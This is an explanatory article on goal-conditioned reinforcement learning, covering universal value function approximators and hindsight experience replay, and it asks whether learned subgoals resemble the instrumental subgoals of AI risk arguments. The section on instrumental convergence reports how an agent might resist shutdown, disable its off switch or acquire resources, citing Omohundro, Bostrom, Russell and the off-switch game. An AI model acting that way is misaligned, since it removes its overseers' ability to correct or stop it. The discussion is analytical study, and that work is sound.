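# Goal-conditioned policies and learned subgoals in deep reinforcement learning, and whether they are instrumental subgoals

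## Reinforcement learning with goals, and the question about instrumental subgoals

A goal-conditioned policy is a learned controller that takes a goal as input along with its observation of the world, so the same controller can pursue many different goals. Some systems add a second learned policy, the manager, which chooses goals for the first, the worker. These goals are called subgoals, meaning intermediate states to reach on the way to finishing a task. Writers on the risks of advanced AI also use the word "subgoal" for things such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, which a capable system might pursue because they help with almost any objective. It is not obvious that the two uses of the word mean the same thing.

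### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. For example, suppose a robot starts in square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The state s is the square the robot stands in. The action a is a step left or right (a step left from square 1 leaves the robot where it is). The reward r is 1 for stepping into square 5, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other step. The policy π is the robot's rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

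The agent's aim is a large total reward, with later rewards counting for less. That total is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from square 1 collects its reward on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. A robot that takes two extra steps gets about 0.59.

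The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. Under the best policy the values in the corridor are 1 in square 4, then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 going back to square 1. Each is 0.9 times its right-hand neighbour, which is a case of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected reward for the step, and s′ is the next state. A state's value is what the best available action gives in immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

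Knowing V does not tell the robot which way to step unless it also knows where each step leads. The action-value function Q(s, a) gets round this. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In square 3, under the best policy from then on, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729, so the robot can compare the two numbers and go right. Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. After each step it applies the Bellman update:

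Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the next actions a′, the bracket is the error in the old estimate, and η sets how much of that error to correct. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and η is 1. The first time the robot reaches square 5, only the entry for stepping right from square 4 changes, from 0 to 1. On the second successful walk, the entry for square 3 becomes 0.9. The estimate for square 1 doesn't change until the fourth successful walk.

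Storing experience speeds this up. A replay buffer is a memory of past steps, each kept as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. If the algorithm goes back over the four steps of the first successful walk in reverse order, the reward spreads all the way to square 1 without any further walking. (Deep learning systems usually draw stored steps at random, which is slower but rests on the same idea.)

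The reuse is valid because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience that a different or older policy collected. The update uses the best next action regardless of what the robot did next, so the robot can learn to walk straight along the corridor from a random stagger. *Learning to Play* (2026) contrasts this with on-policy methods, which estimate values for the policy that is currently choosing the actions.

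A table can cover five squares but not every possible camera image, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The usual method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is to fill a replay buffer and, while data keeps arriving, adjust the network's weights in small steps to bring the two sides of the Bellman equation closer together.

### A goal as an extra input

So far, the robot has learned only one task. To send it to any square on request, an engineer could train five separate policies, or one policy that takes the numbers of both the current square and the target square as input. The policy then becomes π(a|s, g) and the action-value function becomes Q(s, a, g), where g is the goal input. In square 3, the same policy should now move the robot right when g is 5 and left when g is 1.

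Training the policy requires a reward for each goal. In the corridor, r_g is 1 when the robot steps into square g and 0 otherwise. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair of a compact code for the goal and a function that measures progress towards it. The code "4" is a goal only because r₄ rewards the robot for stepping into square 4 and training has shaped the policy's response to that code.

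A goal need not be a complete state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) treats a goal as a yes-or-no test on states, so "any position with this x-coordinate" can be a goal. The goal can also be given as a sentence. In Murphy's example of a graded reward, the reward increases as a numerical encoding of the current image gets closer to an encoding of the sentence. Changing the goal changes only the reward. The length of the corridor and the effect of each step stay the same, which is why Colas and colleagues distinguish "goal" from "task", their word for the whole problem, including the environment.

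### Why long tasks invite subgoals

A reward that arrives only on success gives an agent nothing to learn from until it first succeeds, however it updates its policy. In the five-square corridor this hardly matters, because a robot that steps left or right at random reaches square 5 after 20 steps on average. In a corridor of 101 squares the average is 10,100 steps. If every step left returned the robot to the start, it would need 100 steps right in a row, and the average would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps. Giving a reward of −1 for every step before success, as *Hindsight Experience Replay* does, doesn't solve the problem, because every failed attempt still looks equally bad.

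Distance also weakens the learning signal after the agent has found the reward. With γ = 0.9, the value of square 1 in the long corridor is about 0.00003, and one-step updates have to propagate the reward's effect back through a hundred value estimates.

Suppose we now place a marker every ten squares and reward the robot for reaching the next one. This reward is intrinsic, meaning that the system computes it for itself, whereas the task reward comes from the environment. The nearest marker is close enough for the robot to find by wandering. A policy that has learned to cover ten squares can, if it generalises, do so again from the next marker. A manager choosing among markers makes ten decisions, while a flat policy (a single policy with no manager above it) makes a hundred. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) groups the benefits of hierarchy in a similar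 way: easier exploration, easier assignment of credit to the decisions that mattered, and skills that transfer.

They also describe the drawbacks of subgoals. Some policy that chooses one action at a time is always optimal, so subgoals cannot raise the best achievable return, and restricting the agent to a fixed set of them can lower it. In their example, a ready-made skill for opening doors saves a robot a great deal of learning until it meets a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. Badly chosen subgoals can also make learning slower than having none. So the engineering case for subgoals is that good ones help an agent learn with limited time and data.

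### The argument about instrumental subgoals

The alignment argument, by contrast, assumes that an agent already has an objective and is good at achieving it, and concerns what else the agent will then pursue. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal is one it pursues because it helps to achieve a further goal. For a robot in square 1, reaching square 4 is an instrumental subgoal if the final goal is square 5, but a waste of steps if the final goal is square 2. The worry is about convergent instrumental subgoals, which help with a wide range of final goals.

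An early paper, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies rather than instincts, that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect their utility functions (their rankings of outcomes), protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explicitly calls the resource drives instrumental subgoals that appear in many kinds of system.

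Omohundro's standard example, given in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess robot that picks whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it rates actions that allow a switch-off very low and will act to prevent one. It will also seek more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in concern for who loses them. The argument assumes that the system weighs outcomes like a rational economic agent. Omohundro defends this assumption by saying that self-improving systems will remove their own irrationalities, because an agent with circular preferences, for example, can keep using up resources without gaining anything. A system that does not examine and rewrite itself lacks this pressure to become more rational.

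The most cited version is the instrumental convergence thesis of Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. It has two halves. First, there are several things whose attainment would raise the chance of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. Second, this implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

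- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- resource acquisition

Bostrom attaches conditions that popular retellings tend to omit. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognise instrumental reasons, and Bostrom mostly has superintelligence in mind. An agent that cannot easily acquire resources or turn them into something useful may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. The reason to resist change applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. This helps identify instrumental subgoals, since an agent that holds a subgoal for instrumental reasons should drop it when it stops helping.

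In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the well-known example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. Nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving, but it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) uses a small formal game to model a robot that can disable its own off switch, and shows that its incentive to do so depends on how sure it is of its objective. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Letting an owner who knows the true value decide is worth 7, because the owner stops the bad plans, so the robot gains by leaving the switch alone. A robot that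 is certain of its objective gains nothing from the owner's judgement, and if the owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake, the robot does better by disabling it. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which has a fixed reward function, is closer to the second robot.

Philosophers have since criticized Bostrom's step from the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents will pursue those things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and argues that the first does not establish the second. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same objection to survival, arguing that an agent that also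 values human preferences may have goals that conflict with preserving itself.

The objection seems logically sound, but how much protection it offers depends on what else the agent values. A system trained on one narrow reward may have few other values that weigh against the gain. However, Thorstad mentions and sets aside a doubt about whether it makes sense to describe such a system as having and optimising goals at all.

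### Three meanings of "goal"

That doubt is hard to discuss because "goal" can mean three different things. The first is the goal input, the g in π(a|s, g), which is a vector, image or state that someone or something supplies to a network. The second is the reward used in training. The third is whatever the trained system actually pursues.

In the corridor, the robot can head for a different square from the one specified by its goal input and reward function. Suppose an engineer trains the goal-conditioned robot but carelessly only ever asks for square 5. The network can earn full reward by ignoring g and always stepping right. When the engineer then asks for square 1 from square 3, the goal input is 1 and the reward function would give a reward in square 1, but the robot walks to square 5.

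Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of failure in video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on levels of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran quite skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. They call the training reward the "intended objective" and the reward that the agent appears to optimise the "behavioural objective".

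Another of their experiments is more relevant to subgoals. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Collecting keys had been instrumental in training, but by Bostrom's criterion it no longer behaved like an instrumental subgoal, because the agent kept collecting them after this had stopped helping.

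Many researchers treat the second and third meanings as the same, a view with a respectable precedent in the "reward hypothesis". This hypothesis, which Murphy quotes, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising expected cumulative reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the inference that trained agents therefore want reward. It argues that reward reinforces some computations in the network over others during training, and that the resulting agent need not value reward at all. The CoinRun agent fits this account well enough, but its behaviour in a handful of test levels is compatible with more than one objective, so we can't tell what it pursues instead.

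A stricter version of the third meaning depends on how the system works internally. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest candidate is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences, predicts their results with a learned model and scores them with a learned reward estimate. They consider it an open question how much, if at all, a policy plans this way when it is a single network mapping observations to actions. The instrumental convergence thesis requires goals in something like this third meaning, because only a system that selects its behaviour for its consequences has a use for means to an end.

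A manager's subgoal is a goal in the first sense, a vector or state that one network passes to another. Engineers can read it directly, unlike the CoinRun agent's aims. The remaining questions are whether the manager chooses that subgoal because reaching it serves the task, whether it changes the choice when the subgoal stops helping, and whether its subgoals ever include anything like survival or acquiring resources.

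## Universal value function approximators: one value function for many goals

A manager's subgoals are useful only if its worker knows how to reach them, which takes an estimate for every pairing of a state with a goal. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG-learning that keeps such estimates in a table. The entry DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. There is no reward function. The agent looks up its current state and its goal, and takes the action with the smallest entry. After a step from s to s′, the algorithm moves the entry towards

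1 + min DG(s′, a′, g)

where the minimum runs over the next actions a′. This is Q-learning with step counts in place of discounted rewards.

The update works for any g, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. A robot that steps from square 2 to square 3 on its way to square 5 can use the same step to correct its estimates for squares 1 and 4. Kaelbling's companion paper from the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, reports that with this "all-goals updating", DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as Q-learning to cope with changing goals. The drawback is that the table gets very large, with 400 million entries for a grid of 100 by 100 squares and four moves.

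Kaelbling's remedy in the companion paper was a set of landmarks, fixed in advance. If the goal is far away, the algorithm finds the shortest route through the landmarks and the agent heads for the next one. On a small grid with unreliable moves, this version learned faster at first, but its final routes were slightly worse because they bent towards the landmarks. The agent seldom passed through a landmark, since the algorithm switched to the next one as soon as the agent entered a new region. The algorithm drops these subgoals when they stop helping, as it should if they are instrumental, but only because Kaelbling wrote the rule for dropping them.

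### Pseudo-rewards and pseudo-discounts

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) went beyond reaching states. The system consists of many small learners, called demons, each of which learns the answer to one question about a robot's future, such as how long it will take to hit an obstacle. Each demon has its own reward function and its own rule for when its question ends, and neither has to relate to the robot's main task. In the paper's example of a race, one question might end at the halfway point, although the race continues, while another, of interest to the racer's spouse, ends when the racer comes home for dinner.

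For a goal g that consists of reaching a state, the pseudo-reward R_g(s, a, s′) is the same as r_g in the corridor: 1 if s′ = g and 0 otherwise. The pseudo-discount γ_g(s) is 0 if s = g and the ordinary discount γ everywhere else. The zero cuts off everything that follows, so the pursuit of g ends at the goal even if the episode doesn't. The Bellman equation keeps its form:

Q(s, a, g) = expected value of [ R_g(s, a, s′) + γ_g(s′) · max Q(s′, a′, g) ]

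Because learning is off-policy, all the demons can learn from one stream of experience. Sutton and colleagues had a robot spin at random for 100,000 time steps while eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading. When the experimenters let each demon control the robot, all eight performed close to optimally. A single demon practising its own policy took about 25,000 steps to reach similar performance, so learning eight skills needed only four times as much experience as learning one. However, each demon has its own set of weights, so what it learns about reaching one place doesn't help another demon whose goal is nearby.

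### One network for every goal

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection of demons with a single neural network, V(s, g; θ), called a universal value function approximator (UVFA). The network has weights θ and takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs. Nearby goals tend to have similar values, just as nearby states do, so the network can in principle estimate values for goals it has never trained on.

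"Universal Value Function Approximators" compares two network designs. The concatenated network joins the state and the goal into one input. The two-stream network maps the state to a vector φ(s) and the goal to a vector ψ(g). It then combines these vectors, called embeddings, into a value with a simple function, usually the dot product.

The reason for separating the streams is easiest to see in a small table. For a corridor of four cells with γ = 0.9, the best possible values V(s, g) are:

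| | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| s = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| s = 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s = 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is 0 because a robot already at its goal receives no further reward. Every other entry is 0.9 to the power d − 1, where d is the number of steps to the goal, so the table contains the same information as Kaelbling's distances.

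Suppose the robot has never tried to reach cell 4 from cell 1, so the entry 0.81 is missing. For goal 3, cell 1 is worth 0.9 times as much as cell 2. If the same ratio holds for goal 4, the missing value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct. The same inference can be written as a factorisation, with φ(1) = 0.9, φ(2) = 1, ψ(3) = 1 and ψ(4) = 0.9. Multiplying φ by ψ reproduces the three known entries and fills in the fourth.

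One number per cell isn't always enough. Cells 1 and 3 are equally good for reaching cell 2, which lies between them, so a single number per cell would make them equally good for reaching cell 4 too, and the missing value would wrongly be 1. The embeddings therefore have to be vectors. Reproducing this table exactly takes four numbers for each cell and four for each goal, which saves nothing, but in a large environment many rows and columns are similar, so short vectors can approximate the table. In a maze of four rooms, Schaul and colleagues reconstructed the values with vectors of only three numbers. One number seemed to separate the insides of rooms from their corners, and the other two together indicated the room. The policies became optimal while the value estimates were still improving, presumably because an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly.

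Training has two stages:

1. Lay out the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and factorise it. This gives a target vector for every row and every column. The procedure ignores what the states and goals look like and can cope with missing entries.
2. Train the state network to produce each row's target vector from a description of the state, and the goal network to produce each column's target vector from a description of the goal.

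Factorising can only fill in missing values for states and goals that are already in the table. The goal network can also produce a vector for a new goal. The concatenated network has no separate embeddings to use as training targets, so it has to be trained directly on the values.

### What the 2015 experiments found

The early experiments gave the network the true values, so it did not have to learn them from rewards. In a small grid world with two rooms and deadly lava, two-stage training was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values. In conference slides, Schaul and colleagues reported a speedup of 10 to 100 times.

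"Universal Value Function Approximators" tested unseen goals by training on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room maze and testing on the other half. The learned values were good enough to be useful, but this test is fairly easy because the new goals lie among the old ones. A harder test placed the training goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality was only 24% ± 8%, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100%. Two things helped the agent even in this test. It had already encountered the states in the fourth room, though never as goals, and the state and goal networks shared their first layers so that knowledge about states could carry over to goals.

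Learning from experience was even harder. In the video game Ms Pacman, where each goal was the screen position of a pellet to eat, the researchers first trained 150 demons on images of the screen. They built a UVFA from just 29 of these demons and compared its predictions with the demons' values for five other pellets. The predicted value maps look much like the demons' maps. There is little evidence that the agent could play well using the predictions, since Schaul and colleagues describe the policies only as "decent" in preliminary experiments and give no measurements.

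They also tried dropping the demons and training the UVFA by Q-learning, with its own estimates for the next state as targets (bootstrapping), but this tended to become unstable. An error in one estimate feeds into the targets for others, and a network that generalises over goals can spread it across goals too. Much smaller learning rates sometimes helped, but they slowed learning. Another fix was to replace the dot product with γ raised to the distance between the two embeddings, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. With that change, the network generalised well when trained on about a quarter of the possible state–goal pairs, though its policies fell short of optimal.

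Schaul and colleagues set aside what they call the "thorny issue of where goals come from", and the UVFA has no mechanism for choosing which goals are worth reaching. In most of their experiments the goals are states, and in Ms Pacman the researchers defined them by hand. Citing Kaelbling, they suggest that UVFAs could be used in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level policy could choose any goal g as if it were an action and the UVFA would provide the behaviour for reaching it.

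### How current methods learn values over states and goals

The two-stage method did not become standard. *Bilinear Value Networks* (Hong, Yang and Agrawal, 2022) reports that most algorithms for many goals used the concatenated network by then. It criticizes the 2015 two-stream design because ψ(g) is the same vector wherever the agent stands, even when a wall means the agent must go left from one place and right from another to reach the goal. The state embedding has to make up for this. Long enough vectors can still represent any finite table of values, so the difficulty is in how much the network has to learn. Hong and colleagues made the goal embedding depend on the state too, which sped up learning on several simulated robot tasks.

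Much recent work is offline, meaning that the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. *OGBench* (2024) is a widely used benchmark for this setting. One of its standard methods, GCIVL, still bootstraps. As *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) sets out, it minimises the average of

L( r(s, g) + γV̄(s′, g) − V(s, g) ), where L(x) = |τ − 1(x < 0)| · x²

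over recorded steps from s to s′. V̄ is a copy of the network that supplies the targets, and 1(x < 0) equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The goals come largely from relabelling, which replaces the goal stored with an experience by another, such as a state that the agent reached later.

The parameter τ takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman equation. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is equally far too high. Suppose the recordings contain equally many steps left and right from cell 2, and the goal is cell 4. The targets are 0.9 for going right and 0.729 for going left. An ordinary average would give about 0.81, while this loss gives about 0.88, close to the true value of 0.9. The loss moves the estimate towards the best recorded outcome without needing values for actions that nobody recorded. But GCIVL gives good outcomes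 more weight even when they were due to luck, so its values are too optimistic in environments with randomness.

Other methods build knowledge about distances into the network. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) as learning a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C never takes longer than going via B. The distance can differ by direction, as it should if the route includes a one-way door. Contrastive methods get their values by learning to tell which states followed which in the recordings.

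The design of the network matters a good deal. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the values that GCIVL learned in a maze and found that places just across a wall from the goal got high values, although the walk round was long. The assumption that nearby goals have similar values, which makes generalisation possible, had led to errors here. QRL did not make these errors, so Kang and colleagues swapped the networks between the two methods. GCIVL made smaller errors with QRL's network, while QRL with an ordinary network failed to learn usable values. This suggests that the improvement came from the network rather than the training objective.

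Their own network also has two streams, and it outputs the negative distance between the state and goal embeddings as the value, much like the 2015 fix for instability. An agent built on it had the best results on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. In the largest mazes it succeeded 85% of the time on average, against 22% for QRL and 0% for GCIVL. These results aren't due to the network alone, because the agent also has a manager and an extra smoothing term, but the network beat the alternatives in a flat agent too. On the hardest robot-arm task, with three cubes, the agent had the best success rate, at 11%.

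*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) describes a goal by its column in the table, which gives its distance from every state, so cell 4 of the corridor becomes (3, 2, 1, 0). This description leaves out irrelevant details of an image, and it improved results across 20 OGBench tasks. In practice a network has to learn a compressed version. *DAGR* (2026) learns one using a dot product of state and goal embeddings, then passes the goal embedding to the policy, which is close to the two stages in the 2015 paper. The policy usually still takes state and goal joined into one input, as *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out.

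### Has generalisation to unseen goals improved?

Generalization has clearly held up for new combinations of familiar states and goals. Some OGBench datasets contain only short recordings, and an agent has to piece several together to cross a maze that no single recording crosses. This is a much larger version of the problem of filling in missing values for state-goal pairs.

Goals in a region left out of training, like those in the fourth room, remain difficult. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simulated robots on goals in one quadrant of their workspace and tested them on all four. Performance fell for both a standard contrastive method and a version with rotational symmetry built into its networks, though the symmetric version did better. Symmetry helps here because the other quadrants are rotated copies of the first, which isn't true of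 most new regions.

Arora (2024), in *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, repeated the fourth-room test with a UVFA extended to choose among ready-made skills as well as single actions. It reached the unseen goals efficiently and did better than an ordinary UVFA. The test covered three goals with ten episodes each and measured the number of steps, so the result can't be compared with the 24% from 2015. Hong and colleagues trained a robot arm on near goals and tested it on far ones, or trained it on left goals and tested it on right ones, but they allowed further training on the new goals. Their network adapted faster than a concatenated one, which is useful but easier than reaching the goals at the first attempt.

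*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, without the goal input. It shows that values for enough goals reveal how the environment works, even if the agent never learned an explicit model of it. In the corridor, values for goal 2 alone cannot show whether a step led to cell 1 or cell 3, because both are one step from goal 2. Adding the values for goal 4 distinguishes the two cells. The method holds the learned values fixed and searches for the transition rules that satisfy the Bellman equation.

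Letcher and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-jointed arm that had trained on just four fingertip positions. Its values were only roughly right, but the rules extracted from them were highly accurate. They then trained new policies using only this extracted model. The policies were close to optimal for a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal, and for reaching a particular speed of rotation, although every training goal had been a position. The arm is a small system without randomness. The method also recovered the rules of small grid worlds with random moves, though it needed values for more goals there, and it has not yet been tried on very large environments. The arm's values contained most of the information needed to reach goals far outside its training, but using that information required a separate round of planning.

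## Hindsight experience replay: learning from goals reached by accident

A universal value function approximator takes any goal as input but learns little about goals the agent never reaches. In 2017 a team at OpenAI introduced hindsight experience replay (HER), which reuses a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. *Hindsight Experience Replay* illustrates the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

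### How relabelling works

The engineer must supply HER with two functions. The test f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise. The mapping m(s) takes any state s and returns a goal that s satisfies. If goals are complete states, m(s) is just s. If a goal only specifies where a box should be, m(s) is the position of the box in s. A step that ends in s′ gets a reward of 0 if f_g(s′) = 1 and −1 otherwise.

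Training repeats five steps:

1. Pick a goal g and a starting state, and run the policy for one episode with g as its goal input, adding some randomness to its actions.
2. Store every step of the episode in the replay buffer, along with g and the reward.
3. Choose some extra goals, such as m(s_T), the goal that the episode's final state satisfies.
4. For each extra goal g′, work out what reward every step would have earned under g′, and store another copy of the step with g′ and this new reward.
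5. Draw steps at random from the buffer and use them to update the networks.

The fourth step is valid, as is Kaelbling's all-goals updating, because changing the goal changes the reward but not the effect of any action. However, a policy aiming for g′ might never have chosen the recorded actions, so the learning algorithm has to be off-policy. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 follow-up from OpenAI, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues call the relabelled data "extremely off-policy". Ordinary replay data come from a slightly older version of the policy, whereas HER replaces the goal the policy was given.

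Unlike Kaelbling's method, HER applies each step to only a few goals, most of which the agent reached, so the buffer always contains some successes.

### A three-bit example

The paper's simplest test is a bit-flipping problem. The state is a string of n bits, action i flips bit i, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting string into a random goal string. Suppose n is 3, the start is 000 and the goal is 111. The agent flips bit 1, then bit 2, then bit 1 again, and ends at 010.

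| Step | Reward under goal 111 | Reward under goal 010 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 → 100 (flip bit 1) | −1 | −1 |
| 100 → 110 (flip bit 2) | −1 | −1 |
| 110 → 010 (flip bit 1) | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, every step looks equally bad. HER stores the episode again with 010 as the goal, and this copy contains a success.

The first flip was unnecessary, since flipping bit 2 straight away would have turned 000 into 010. The wasted flip does no harm in Q-learning, because the stored step records only that flipping bit 1 leads from 000 to 100. If the episode ends at the goal and γ is 0.98, the correct value of flipping bit 1 for goal 010 is −1.98, while flipping bit 2 is worth 0. The agent will prefer to flip bit 2 once it has some experience of doing so.

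None of these steps reached 111, but they still help the network learn to reach it. The network takes both the current string and the target as inputs, so it can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the target.

The agent never selected 010 as a goal. Its goal input was 111 throughout the episode, and the training procedure chose 010 afterwards because the episode happened to end there. Nor was 010 a means of reaching 111. It has two wrong bits, while the string before it, 110, had only one. A relabelled goal is therefore not an instrumental subgoal of the agent, even when it is a state that the agent passed through on the way to something else. (Some hierarchical systems, such as HIRO and HAC, also relabel the subgoals that a manager chose.)

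DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, solved the problem for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 bits with it. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and an episode visits at most 51 of them, so exploring more cleverly would hardly help.

### Experiments with a robot arm

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box across a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it had to lift a box to a target in the air. The goal was the target position of the object, and an attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of it, or 20 cm for sliding.

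The learning algorithm was DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions such as gripper movements. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three tasks almost perfectly. To make pick-and-place easier, the team started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

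HER also helped when every episode had the same goal. Training was faster with varied goals, so it may be better to train on many goals even when only one matters.

The choice of extra goals made a difference. The paper compares four strategies, which give different options for the second step of the three-bit episode, from 100 to 110:

| Strategy | Source of the extra goals | Options for this step |
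|---|---|---|
| final | the last state of the episode | 010 |
| future | random later states in the episode | 110, 010 |
| episode | random states from the whole episode | 000, 100, 110, 010 |
| random | random states from all training so far | any string seen so far |

All the strategies except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Only "future" solved sliding almost perfectly, and it worked best with four or eight extra goals per step. With more than eight, performance fell because too few of the steps in the buffer had their original goals. Even with four extra goals per step, relabelled copies make up 80% of the buffer.

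The "future" strategy picks at random among the later states. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (Luu and Yoo, 2021) instead favoured goals whose current value estimates had large errors, since the agent should learn the most from these. On four simulated robot tasks, this method needed 2.9 times fewer samples than ordinary HER.

The OpenAI team also tried the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, using a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five attempts. It had been trained on exact positions, and small errors in the estimates made it fail. After the team retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five attempts. Five attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that a skill learned from yes-or-no rewards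 in simulation can work on real hardware.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A more traditional remedy for rare success is a shaped reward, which gives the agent partial credit for getting closer. In the bit-flipping problem, a penalty equal to the number of wrong bits would be enough. For the robot arm, the team tried rewards of the form

r = λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

where d and d′ are the object's distances from the target before and after the step, and λ and p are settings. DDPG failed on all three tasks with every version they tried, with or without HER.

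*Hindsight Experience Replay* offers two explanations for the shaped reward's poor performance. The shaped reward depends on distance at every step, whereas success depends only on where the object ends up. The shaped reward also discourages early clumsy attempts. With λ and p both 1, a robot that knocks the box from 10 cm away to 12 cm away gets −2, while a robot that leaves it alone gets 0. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box.

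Plappert and colleagues later found that HER could also learn from distance-based rewards, though it again worked best with sparse ones. They tested it on revised versions of the arm tasks and on tasks for a simulated hand with 24 joints. Without HER, DDPG usually learned more easily from distance-based rewards. They suggest that sparse rewards suit HER because the value network only has to distinguish success from failure, and because a distance-based reward favours the most direct route even when it would be better to get a good grip first. The evidence therefore favours sparse rewards when relabelling is available, but it doesn't show that shaping is a bad idea in general.

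*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) adds a shaping reward only at recorded states that a separate value function scores as progress towards the goal. This method outperformed a standard flat method on average and was competitive with methods that use a manager. The intermediate states affect only the training rewards, and the trained policy never receives them as subgoals.

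### Mistaking luck for skill

Relabelling can mislead the agent if the environment is random. Suppose the corridor robot in square 1 can also jump, which lands it in square 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability and ends the episode. If the goal is square 4 and reaching it still gives a reward of 1, a jump has an expected return of 0.25. Walking there takes three steps and has a return of 0.81 with γ = 0.9, so the robot should walk.

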